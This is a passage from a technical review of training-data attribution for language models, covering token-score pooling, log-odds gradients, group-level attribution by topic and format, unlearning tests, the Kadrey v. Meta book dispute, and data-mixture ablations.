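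For 150 subsets of CIFAR-10, the method cut the time for a ResNet-18 image classifier from 75 hours to 5.4 hours, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Using 50 clusters raised the correlation to 0.94. For two smaller networks, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.99, and the method was 15.3 and 11.7 times faster. The method approximates ordinary influence estimates, so any error in those estimates remains.

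Grouping also saves computation when measuring interactions between examples, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* uses 10,000 clusters. If these were equal in size, considering only pairs within the same cluster would reduce the number of pairs by a factor of about 10,000, and each example would still get its own score.

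Grouping saves the most computation when effects are measured by retraining. Without repeats to average out noise, leaving out each of C4's 365 million passages in turn would take 365 million training runs plus one on the full corpus, while leaving out each of 20 data sources takes 21 runs in total. Better gradient software doesn't change these counts, so retraining experiments still depend on groups.

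## How are token scores combined into a score for a document?

A document is a group of tokens, and most gradient methods score it by adding or averaging the scores of its tokens. Hundreds of irrelevant tokens can then outweigh a few important ones. Averaging only the highest token scores is much better at finding documents that state a fact, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removing the document. This matters because, as noted earlier, the documents that most affect a model's answer often don't state it.

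### Splitting a document's gradient

As explained above, a linear layer's gradient for a whole text is the sum of $g_t a_t^\top$ over positions $t$, where $a_t$ is the layer's input and $g_t$ is the loss gradient at its output. Multiply the query gradient for the layer by the layer's inverse Hessian, and arrange the result as a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the layer's weights. The layer's contribution to the document's score is then

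$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^\top V a_t$$

A token's score is the sum of the terms for its position $t$ across all layers. Yu and colleagues, who planted invented facts in the test described earlier, take this split by token and layer from 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues. In this section, a positive score means that training on the text lowers the loss on the answer.

If a method ignores the Hessian, $V$ is simply the query gradient, which is also a sum over positions. The product of the two gradients then becomes a sum over pairs of tokens, which Liu and colleagues write as

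$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} (a_t \cdot a'_s)(g_t \cdot g'_s)$$

where the primes mark the query. A pair adds a lot to the score when the layer received similar inputs at the two positions and the two losses pushed its output in similar directions.

A token's score differs from the effect of deleting the token. The input $a_t$ contains information from earlier tokens, because the model processes each token in context. The gradient $g_t$ also depends on the losses on later tokens, because the layer's output at one position affects the predictions that follow. Deleting a token would change those later predictions. For example, the highest score in "the moon is 3,475 kilometres across" might be at the number, but deleting "moon" would remove the fact just as well.

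### Adding, averaging or choosing the highest scores

Suppose a 400-token document contains five relevant tokens that each score 1.0. The other 395 scores are noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The document's average score is 5/400, or 0.0125, and the noise gives that average a standard error of about 0.01, so the average is only 1.25 standard errors above zero. In a corpus of a million unrelated documents of the same length, about 106,000 would score higher by chance.

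The five highest scores average 1.0 for this document and about 0.5 for a document that contains only noise. The noise-only average has a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across documents, so the relevant document is easy to pick out. Adding up all the scores would not help, because the total is 5 and its noise has a standard deviation of 4, the same ratio as before.

The choice between adding and averaging matters when documents differ in length. The table compares this document with two others, ignoring noise.

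| Document | Sum | Average | Average of top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, five of which score 1.0 | 5 | 0.0125 | 1.0 |
| 12 tokens, each scoring 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 tokens, each scoring 0.002 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The sum ranks the long document first, while the average ranks the short one first. The sum is the right choice for estimating the effect of removing a document, because training usually gives every token equal weight, so a longer document has more chances to change the model. Ranking long documents higher is a problem mainly when errors in the token scores also add up.

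Another option, unit normalisation, divides each document's gradient by the gradient's magnitude. Long texts tend to have large gradients, so this stops them from dominating the ranking. Chang and colleagues found it essential when they searched all of C4 for passages behind factual answers. Without normalisation, their gradient method often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, and a passage stating the fact appeared in its top ten for 1.5% of facts. With normalisation, the figure was 39.3%. But a normalised score depends only on the gradient's direction, so two documents can get the same score even if removing one would change the model ten times as much as removing the other.

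Top-k pooling, which uses only the highest token scores, has a milder length bias. A longer document has more chances to contain high scores by luck. With the same noise as before, the average of the top five scores would be about 0.18 for a 12-token document, 0.51 for 400 tokens and 0.65 for 4,000.

Top-k pooling also works badly when the evidence is spread across many tokens, as is likely with writing style, which affects most of a text. If every token in a 400-token document scored 0.1 on average, the document's average would be ten standard errors above zero. Its top-five average would be about 0.61, only two standard deviations above the top-five average expected from pure noise. The method also ignores negative scores, so a document with five tokens at +1 and five at −1 gets the same top-five score as one with only the five positive tokens. For these reasons, adding up top-k scores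 does not give a sound estimate of a whole website's effect.

### Divided and packed documents

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so long documents have to be split into chunks. Adding up the chunks' scores gives the document's first-order influence, provided the chunks match those used in training and do not overlap, since overlap would count some tokens twice.

One method in *DataDignity* instead scores a long document by its best chunk. This suits a search for a single fact, but it favours books over short articles because books have more chunks. If chunk scores were pure noise, the best of 100 chunks would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

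The opposite problem arises when developers pack several short documents into one training sequence to avoid wasting space. A recipe and a football report might share a sequence, and a single score for that sequence would credit each document with the effects of both. Token scores solve most of this problem because one can add up the scores of each document's tokens separately.

The separation is complete if the developer blocked attention across document boundaries. Otherwise, the recipe also serves as context for the football report, so some of the report's loss contributes to the recipe's token scores. Normalising the gradient of the whole sequence would also make the recipe's score depend on which document shared its sequence.

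### Testing the rules with invented facts

In the main version of their test, Yu and colleagues taught 50 of the invented functions to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in styles such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. A second task was to learn rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as sending a suitcase to "Birch" if it has a red strap. For each question, a method's recall is the share of the $N$ relevant documents that it places in its top $N$.

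Repetition was not the only reason for the collapse in TRAK's recall described earlier, when the number of documents per function rose from one to fifty. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When a version kept 126,976 numbers, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when each function had one document, but only four times when each had fifty.

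They then added distractors, short lines in the same format as the test questions but about other functions, and TRAK's recall fell to almost zero. Averaging over tokens gave the distractors a large advantage because they had about 12 tokens each, compared with around 250 for the real documents.

Part of the difficulty comes from the usual training loss, which is called cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds when computing the gradients of training documents. If $p$ is the probability given to the correct token, the two losses are

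$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives $-1/p$ for the first and $-1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ for the second, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

The gradients of cross-entropy and log-odds point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model already predicts confidently. At $p = 0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. After training, the tokens that state a learned fact are often the ones the model predicts most confidently, so cross-entropy can bring their scores close to zero. With log-odds, the functions' answer tokens were 5 to 11 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring positions as in the whole document. With cross-entropy, they were about as common there as in the whole document, or less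 common.

The table shows recall for the plain dot product of gradients, with fifty documents per fact or rule. "Top 10" is the average of the ten highest token scores.

| Task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

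Changing the loss was enough when there were only functions, but both changes were needed when there were also distractors. With distractors, much of the benefit of top-k pooling came from removing length bias. Across different numbers of documents per function, log-odds scores had a mean recall of 0.05 when token scores were averaged within each document and 0.85 when they were summed. Without distractors, the documents were of similar length, and summing and averaging worked equally well.

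The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all three tasks. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, gained the least and did badly with distractors even after both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar's normalisation gives short documents too much weight, but they did not test this.

Keeping separate token scores slows attribution. EK-FAC took about 45% longer with 2,500 documents, and a group of methods that compress gradients took about two and a half times as long.

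These tests are artificial in ways that probably help the new scoring rules. The answer to each function question is a single new token, so the relevant evidence is easy to isolate. The routing rules need more context, and the best $k$ for them was larger. An auditor of a real model would have no known answers to use in choosing $k$. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three versions tested.

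### Influence and factual support

To check whether highly ranked documents affect the answer, Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, a separate benchmark with 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model and chose 50 facts that it had learned. The training set contained 11,522 examples that stated at least one of these facts. For each method, they removed the same number of examples according to that method's ranking, then retrained the model with up to eight seeds.

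| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Top-ranked by TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC with log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All fact-stating examples | 100% | 9 |

Switching the loss to log-odds increased TRAK's effect 4.9 times. This is good evidence that the log-odds gradient finds influential data, even though the model was trained with cross-entropy. A plausible reason is that the log-odds gradient partly restores a token's contribution from earlier in training, before the model became confident about it. Top-k pooling made little difference. With log-odds, it changed the fall in accuracy by at most six points in either direction.

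Removing every example that stated the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The examples that mattered more seem to have taught general patterns. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest with log-odds also lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces, but hardly changed accuracy on facts of different kinds. The model might therefore still be able to guess a fact after an auditor deleted every statement of it.

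Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in pretraining when they searched C4 for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact in its top ten 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But one extra training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the answer's probability by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for one chosen by BM25.

Many of the influential passages supplied a pattern or an association. When the question was whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu with links to Ethiopia. About 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

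Some of the gap comes from errors in the scores. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top-scoring passages repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. Chang and colleagues suggest that such weakly relevant statements can add up to a high score over a whole passage, as in the 5,000-token example above. Passages that state very common facts may also score too low, because the model learned those facts early and their gradients were small by the end of training.

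Testing with an extra training step also favours gradient methods, because it measures the effect of a small step from the finished model, which is close to what a gradient score at that model predicts. Yu and colleagues' retraining results are stronger evidence that influence and factual support differ, although they come from a much smaller model.

### Scoring documents without training gradients

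Some methods avoid computing a gradient for each training document. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the model's output more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of every training text under both copies and score each text by the absolute difference between its two losses. The assumption is that if learning the output changes the model's predictions on a text, learning the text also changed the model's prediction of the output.

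This method also pools token scores, because each loss is an average over tokens. If one token becomes easier to predict and another harder, the changes can cancel in the text's score. Berdoz and colleagues also calculated the absolute change for each token and used it to highlight parts of a text, but did not test whether the highlighted tokens caused the output. The absolute value also hides whether a text made the output more or less likely.

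They tested the method on small models trained on either 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts or 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For each output, they took one training step on the ten highest-ranked texts and measured the relative change in the output's probability. On Wikipedia, the average change was 78% for their method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar. On the books, where style mattered more, it was 355% for their method, 103% for BM25 and 56% for TrackStar. Using both copies worked better than using either one alone.

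These results conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that TrackStar identifies influential text better than BM25. TrackStar did no better than random selection on Wikipedia here, so it may work poorly on such small models. The measure was also different, since it counted decreases in probability as well as increases.

Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the book model without the top-ranked texts for four outputs. Removing the texts chosen by their method raised the loss on the outputs more than removing those chosen by other methods. Four outputs is a small sample, though, and the removal was incomplete. The texts were 256-token blocks that each overlapped the next by half, so removing a single block left almost all of its words in the neighbouring blocks. The method also needs two passes over the training data for each output, so it would be impractical for a large corpus.

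*DataDignity* trains a separate model to match answers to documents. The researchers first trained nine language models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the paper's fabricated encyclopedia of 3,537 articles. They then asked each model about the articles, both plainly and in four disguised forms, such as role-play or an indirect question. The matching model compares features of an answer with features of each document. It learns from known pairs, with the altered "anti-documents" as wrong choices, and the researchers tested it on articles held out from its training.

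The matching model ranked a correct source in its top ten for 52.2% of questions on average. The best of eleven text-search methods, chosen separately for each language model and type of question, did so for 37.3%. A simpler method that combined text search with the language model's internal activity reached 42.3%. The matching model did best on plain questions (77.2%) and worst on indirect ones (17.7%).

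*DataDignity* did not include any influence-function methods in its comparison or retrain a model without the highest-ranked documents. It warns that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer. Its matching model also needs many answers whose sources are already known, which an auditor of an ordinary pretrained model would rarely have.

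## How does the choice of unit change the conclusion?

Adding up document scores can rank one website first, while averaging the same scores can rank another first. A group can also look irrelevant because the scores of its helpful and harmful documents cancel out. Before calculating a group score, a researcher therefore has to decide where to draw the group's boundaries, whether groups may overlap, and how to combine their members' scores. These choices matter in practice, as in an analysis of 576 kinds of web text where one tiny category produced much of the most striking pattern.

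### Where to draw the boundaries

A researcher can also group pages by format, date or author, in addition to the websites, topics and datasets described earlier. Each grouping suits a different decision. A website score helps a developer decide whether to download the site again, while an author score is more useful for paying a writer.

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that authors, publishers and platforms have competing interests in the same text. They suggest that a blanket licence may settle some financial claims without detailed attribution. But a writer who wants to build a reputation needs credit by name.

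Broad units also make it harder to act on a result. If an author asks for their work to be removed, a developer who knows only which datasets contain it has to delete those datasets entirely. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, *OriginBlame* (2026) reduced over-deletion from 101 times to 1.3 times by tracking the authors of each record.

Websites and dates often come with the data, but topics and formats usually require a classifier. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a widely applicable set of 24 topics, such as health and religion, and 24 formats, such as news articles and user reviews. The researchers defined these categories by reviewing existing web directories, having a large language model label sample pages, and refining the categories after checking the labels by hand. Each page has one topic and one format, so it belongs to exactly one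 of 576 bins.

Alternatively, an algorithm can find clusters. Wettig and colleagues compared the two approaches by choosing a data mixture for each kind of group and training models with about 1 billion parameters. They tailored the mixtures to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the average covers nine benchmarks.

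| Groups used to choose the mixture | Average | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| Clusters | 53.2 | 59.4 | 66.1 |
| Topics | 53.7 | 56.2 | 70.3 |
| Formats | 53.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Topics crossed with formats | 54.6 | 60.1 | 69.7 |

The averages for clusters, topics and formats differ by at most 0.5 points, which could easily be run-to-run noise. Scores on individual benchmarks differ more. Grouping by topic helped most with school science but slightly lowered the HellaSwag score, while grouping by format raised it.

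A researcher who uses attribution scores to form clusters cannot use the same scores as evidence that a cluster matters. If a million scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% would average about 2.7. The researcher needs to choose the groups before seeing the scores, or test them on new questions or by retraining.

Even websites can overlap if they publish the same article. A developer who removes duplicates may keep only one site's copy, and that site then gets all the credit.

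### Total, average and cancellation

In a hypothetical example, three websites contain documents that each raise or lower a benchmark score by a known amount, and these effects add up. Half of site C's documents have an effect of +1 and the other half −1.

| Website | Documents | Average effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | +0.001 | +1,000 |
| B | 100 | +1 | +100 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

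Removing site A would do ten times as much harm as removing site B. But if a developer has room for only 100 more documents, documents like B's would help 1,000 times as much as documents like A's. The total therefore better measures what a whole source contributed, while the average per document is more useful for deciding which kind of document to collect, as long as new documents resemble the old ones.

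Site C's score of zero correctly predicts that removing the whole site would change nothing. But keeping only the helpful half of the site would add 500, five times as much as site B.

Dividing a website into meaningful parts and checking whether the same difference between their scores appears on new questions is a more reliable way to detect cancellation than reporting positive and negative scores separately or averaging their absolute values. Those two methods make noise look like influence. If a website had no effect and its scores were noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute value would still be about 0.8.

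A's larger total is also less certain than B's. Suppose each document's estimated score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in A's total then has a standard deviation of 1,000, as large as the total itself, while the error in B's total has a standard deviation of 10. A bias of 0.001 shared by every document would account for all of A's total.

An average effect also depends on whether every document or every token gets equal weight. If a site has nine 100-token documents with no effect and one 9,100-token document with an effect of +1, the average is 0.1 when documents count equally and 0.91 when they are weighted by length.

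### Which kinds of text support social reasoning?

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used WebOrganizer to study OLMo 3 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They chose four benchmarks to separate subject matter from type of ability:

- SocialIQA, for social reasoning about everyday situations;
- the social science questions in MMLU, for social knowledge;
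- ARC-Challenge, for reasoning about science;
- the science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) questions in MMLU, for STEM knowledge.

The training corpus, Dolma 3, had about 1.26 billion unique documents. Matlin and colleagues sorted 1.10 billion of them into the 576 bins and sampled up to 10,000 from each bin, which gave 5,678,621 documents with about 10.5 billion tokens. They scored each document against each benchmark's average gradient using TrackStar, the compressed-gradient method described earlier, and averaged the scores within each bin. The whole project took the equivalent of about 37,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, including 20,000 to compute gradients for the sampled documents.

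They then rescaled the 576 averages for each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of +2 is two standard deviations above the average bin. These scores show which bins stand out, but not how many points of accuracy the model would lose without them.

Social reasoning drew on different bins from the other three abilities. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other benchmarks. Technical documentation was the highest-scoring format for the other three, with average scores between 1.97 and 2.40, but scored only 0.44 for SocialIQA. Customer support was SocialIQA's highest-scoring format, at 1.07. Literature and social life (which covers family and friendships) had positive scores for SocialIQA and negative scores for the other three.

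Matlin and colleagues checked how much these patterns depended on particular bins by resampling the bins to compute bootstrap intervals. The table gives SocialIQA's score minus the average score of the other three benchmarks.

| Topic or format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | −1.76 | −2.31 to −1.27 |
| Social life | +0.59 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Customer support | +1.28 | +0.20 to +3.15 |
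| Literature | +1.09 | +0.01 to +2.94 |

The first two differences are fairly stable. The wide intervals for customer support and literature suggest that a few bins produce much of the effect. The intervals don't account for errors in the attribution method or for how much the scores would change if OLMo were retrained with another seed.

### The effect of one small bin

Matlin and colleagues report a SocialIQA score of +16.0 for the bin that combines literature and customer support, but negative scores for the other benchmarks: −7.3 for social science knowledge, −1.9 for ARC-Challenge and −5.8 for STEM knowledge. They describe the bin's contents as short question-and-answer texts about book clubs, with plenty of dialogue.

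This bin holds about 34,000 documents, roughly one in 32,000 of those sorted. The largest bin, academic writing about science and technology, holds 44.4 million. Equal sampling took 10,000 documents from each. For the small bin to match the large one's total effect, its documents would need an average effect about 1,300 times as high.

The small bin accounts for 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's 576 scores. Without it, the average for customer support would fall from 1.07 to about 0.42, just below the average for documentation. The bin also accounts for about four fifths of the difference between SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge for the literature topic.

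That difference, 0.91, was the largest between the two reasoning benchmarks, while the largest between the two knowledge benchmarks was 0.63. Matlin and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning draws on more subject-specific text than knowledge does. Without the small bin, the largest reasoning difference on the published scale would be 0.67, for travel, so this evidence is much weaker than it first appears.

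The broader finding holds up better. Without this bin, SocialIQA's correlations with the other three benchmarks rise to about 0.35–0.37, still well below the correlations among those three. Matlin and colleagues are therefore right that one bin does not explain the whole pattern, though including it makes the pattern look considerably stronger.

A bin this small may not represent a meaningful kind of text. Matlin and colleagues report that the classifiers chose the right topic for 93.5% of test pages and the right format for 91.8%. The original labelling model had classified those pages with confidence, so accuracy across the whole web is probably lower. If the classifiers wrongly placed just one page in 32,000 in this bin, those mistakes alone could fill it. The bin could also consist mostly of pages from a few websites with the same layout, and its score would then reflect those sites more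 than literature or customer support.

Sampling each bin equally was a reasonable way to study rare kinds of text, because a proportional sample of the same size would have left 426 bins with fewer than 10,000 documents. However, it measures average contributions, not totals. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by token count, the scores kept their signs, but technical and tutorial bins made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. A developer deciding which rare texts to look for might use the unweighted ranking, but identifying what contributed most to the finished model requires the weighted one.

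Even the weighted ranking is only a rough guide to total effect, because TrackStar's normalised scores do not reflect the size of each document's effect. OLMo's training mix also repeated some documents, so its 1.26 billion unique documents appeared about 3.87 billion times in total.

Another gap is that the researchers left code and mathematics out of the 576 bins. Dedicated sources of educational code and mathematics made up about 7% and 2.6% of the corpus. The analysis can therefore show that technical documentation scored higher than news for STEM questions, but not whether it scored higher than these more obvious sources.

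The paper also gives two ranges, 0.53–0.86 and 0.76–0.86, for the correlations among the other three benchmarks. It reports that their average correlation with each other is 0.52 higher than SocialIQA's average correlation with them. SocialIQA's average is about 0.12, so theirs should be about 0.64. This fits the wider range but not the narrower one, which the project's website uses. One set of figures may come from an earlier analysis. With either range, SocialIQA correlates less with the other three than they do with each other, but the size of the gap is unclear.

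### What unlearning confirmed

To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn selected documents while trying to preserve its performance on documents from other topics. For each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark with unlearning random documents from the same topic. They ran each comparison with three seeds. A positive number in the table means that unlearning the influential documents did more damage than unlearning the random ones.

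| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is clear for social reasoning and weak for STEM knowledge, where the effect was significant in one of two tests. There was no clear effect for social science knowledge, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. The paper describes the random sets as equal in size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive page from the same project, lists 1,000 documents in each. If the larger figure is correct, the SocialIQA result is stronger, since unlearning more documents would normally do more damage.

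However, the experiment tested documents within topics, not the 576 bins. The researchers never unlearned the unusual literature and customer-support bin by itself. The SocialIQA result therefore supports the document scores more directly than it supports the map.

Matlin and colleagues also tested whether dividing the corpus by topic helped. They unlearned about 200 influential documents from either the top-scoring topic or the whole corpus, then measured selectivity, which is the damage to the intended benchmark divided by the average damage to the other three. For SocialIQA, selectivity was 8.6 when the documents came from the top-scoring topic and 14.4 when they came from the whole corpus. Restricting the search to one topic also reduced selectivity for both sets of MMLU questions. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell too little for a useful comparison.

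Choosing the topic after small trial runs gave better results. Unlearning within the chosen topic was 2.2 times as selective as unlearning from the whole corpus for SocialIQA and 1.5 times as selective for STEM knowledge, but only 0.15 times as selective for social science knowledge. Restricting unlearning to one topic can therefore help, but the topic with the highest attribution score may be the wrong choice.

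Attribution and unlearning results differed more sharply on ToMBench, a test of understanding other people's thoughts and intentions. On questions about hints, social blunders and strange stories, Matlin and colleagues found that unlearning social-life documents reduced performance far more than unlearning any other topic. But social life had only a middling attribution score, and the two methods' rankings of topics were almost unrelated.

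A later version of the paper repeats the work on two other open models trained on different corpora, Comma v0.1 (trained on public-domain and openly licensed text) and DCLM-Baseline-7B. Unlearning again selectively damaged the intended ability, but the bins that mattered were not the same as for OLMo. This could happen if bins with the same name contain different texts, or if one corpus has plenty of substitutes for text that is scarce in another. The OLMo bin results are therefore poor evidence that a particular kind of text is important for social reasoning in general.

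### One book or all books?

The choice of unit can also favour one side in a legal dispute. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models without permission. Meta argued that a single book's effect on a model was indistinguishable from noise. This is plausible when the effect is measured on a broad benchmark, because a 130,000-token book makes up less than one ten-millionth of a 2-trillion-token corpus, and researchers have struggled to detect the effect of one example even in far smaller datasets.

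By contrast, the evidence suggests that books as a group are valuable. The court wrote that "books make for especially valuable training data", according to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. The Guild also quotes a Meta employee calling books the "best resources we can think of". The law firm Finnegan notes that the court thought a whole book would do more to train a model than half of one. These statements do not measure the effect of removing books. Ablations, which compare models trained with and without books, provide more direct evidence.

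A single book's effect can be too small to detect even if books as a whole matter a great deal. Suppose each of 100,000 books raises benchmark accuracy by 0.00001 points and the effects add up, for a total of 1 point. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.1 points, then by the formula given earlier, detecting one book's effect would take about 800 million runs per arm, while one run per arm could be enough to detect the effect of all the books together.

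The collection's effect probably would not equal the sum of the individual books' effects, because similar books can substitute for one another. Dividing the total effect equally among the books would therefore misstate what each one adds to the rest. But treating each book's effect as zero and adding up the zeros would make the whole collection appear to have no effect.

Between these extremes are groupings such as all the plaintiffs' books, one publisher's catalogue, or all the books in a genre. An estimate for a single book helps show whether losing that title would matter to Meta. It reveals little about whether Meta would pay for access to a large collection, because that requires a comparison with a model trained without the whole collection.

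*Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (Authors Alliance, 2025) reports that on 25 June 2025 the judge ruled Meta's training was fair use. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, the court accepted the copying of entire books partly because models work better with more high-quality material. The ruling therefore did not depend on showing that books were unimportant. The court also considered harm to the market for the original books, which is separate from how much the books improved the model. AI-generated books could compete with an author's work even if removing that author's books from the training data would have made no measurable difference to the model.

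## How are data-source ablations designed and extrapolated to large models?

Comparing models trained with and without a data source avoids the approximations behind influence scores, but the measured effect depends on what replaces the missing data. Few developers can afford a full-sized training run for every source, so they usually run ablations on small models and assume that the effects will be similar in large ones. Very different datasets tend to rank in much the same order whether they are tested on small or larger models. Small-model rankings are less reliable on some benchmarks, and probably also when the datasets are similar.

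### Choosing a design

The simplest design leaves one source out of the full mixture. Another adds one source to a smaller base corpus. The two can give different results when sources overlap. Suppose two encyclopedias contain the same facts, and adding either or both to a web corpus raises accuracy by 2 points. Each encyclopedia's measured effect is then 2 points when it is added alone, but zero when it is left out of the full mixture.

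A developer can also vary a source's share of the corpus instead of removing it, which may reveal that the source helps at 10% but does harm at 60%. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of comparison in *DataDecide*, which trained models on 25 datasets. For some datasets, they removed code alone, code and mathematics together, Reddit posts, or a set of instructions from the Dolma 1.7 corpus. For others, they mixed Dolma with a second corpus in three proportions.

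Changing the data late in training takes less compute, because every version can start from the same partly trained model. However, this method measures what a source adds to a model that has already learned from the earlier data. Leaving a source out of the last stage also doesn't undo what the model learned from it earlier.

### What replaces the missing data

Removing a source either shortens training or makes the result depend on the data that replaces it. The table shows the options for removing books from a mixture of three sources, in billions of tokens.

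| Version | Web | Code | Books | Total | What a comparison with the full mixture measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | |
| Shorter training | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | Books against no extra training |
| Web replaces books | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | Books against more web text |
| Code replaces books | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | Books against more code |
| Both scaled up | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 | Books against more of the remaining mixture |

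Removing books and training for less time is the right comparison for a developer who has run out of other text. A developer choosing between a book licence and more web pages needs an ablation that replaces the books with web text.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested two designs using models of 374 million parameters, with five seeds per mixture. In the "competitive" design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the "additive" design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text plus up to the same amount of code. They also trained text-only models on the same total numbers of tokens to separate the effect of code from that of longer training. They note that an earlier experiment by Longpre and colleagues removed code without controlling for the amount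 of data.

Accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic peaked at 40–50% code in the competitive design and then tended to fall, while in the additive design it rose modestly. The loss of ordinary text could explain the fall. But the additive mixtures stopped at 50% code, so the experiment doesn't show whether more code would have lowered accuracy even with no text removed.

Replacement data can also run out. If code makes up 5% of the available tokens, a mixture with 40% code may have to repeat it eight times. The mixing method used to develop the Olmo 3 models, described in *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), limits such repeats. When the researchers relaxed the limit, the recommended share of software-development pages rose and the share of literature fell. The method had apparently been using literature in place of more useful text that was scarce. A source's value in an ablation therefore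 depends partly on how much data the developer has from other sources.

### Fitting performance to proportions

Mixture regression replaces separate ablations with one set of runs. Researchers train many small models on random proportions of the sources, then fit a function that predicts performance from the proportions. The fitted effects can be used to attribute performance to whole sources.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. The data came from 17 sources in the Pile, an open corpus, and the models' loss on held-out web text was the target. If $x_i$ is the share of source $i$, the simplest version of RegMix is a linear regression:

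$$y = \omega_0 + \omega_1 x_1 + \dots + \omega_n x_n$$

RegMix also fitted LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. It can represent interactions between sources but doesn't give each source a single coefficient. On 64 new mixtures, each used to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.88 for linear regression and 0.97 for LightGBM. The mixture RegMix chose did better than all 64.

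Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, work first released in 2024, instead proposed a formula for the loss $L_i$ on text of type $i$:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, x_j\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the loss on text type $i$ that no change of mixture can remove, and $t_{ij}$ describes how source $j$ affects the loss on that type. They fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, web text and books and tested it on eight others. Its average error was 0.037 on code and under 0.01 on the other two. A constant guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses had an average error of 0.88 on code. For larger models, they extrapolated each mixture's loss to more training steps and parameters, then fitted the formula to the extrapolated losses.

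### Why each coefficient is relative

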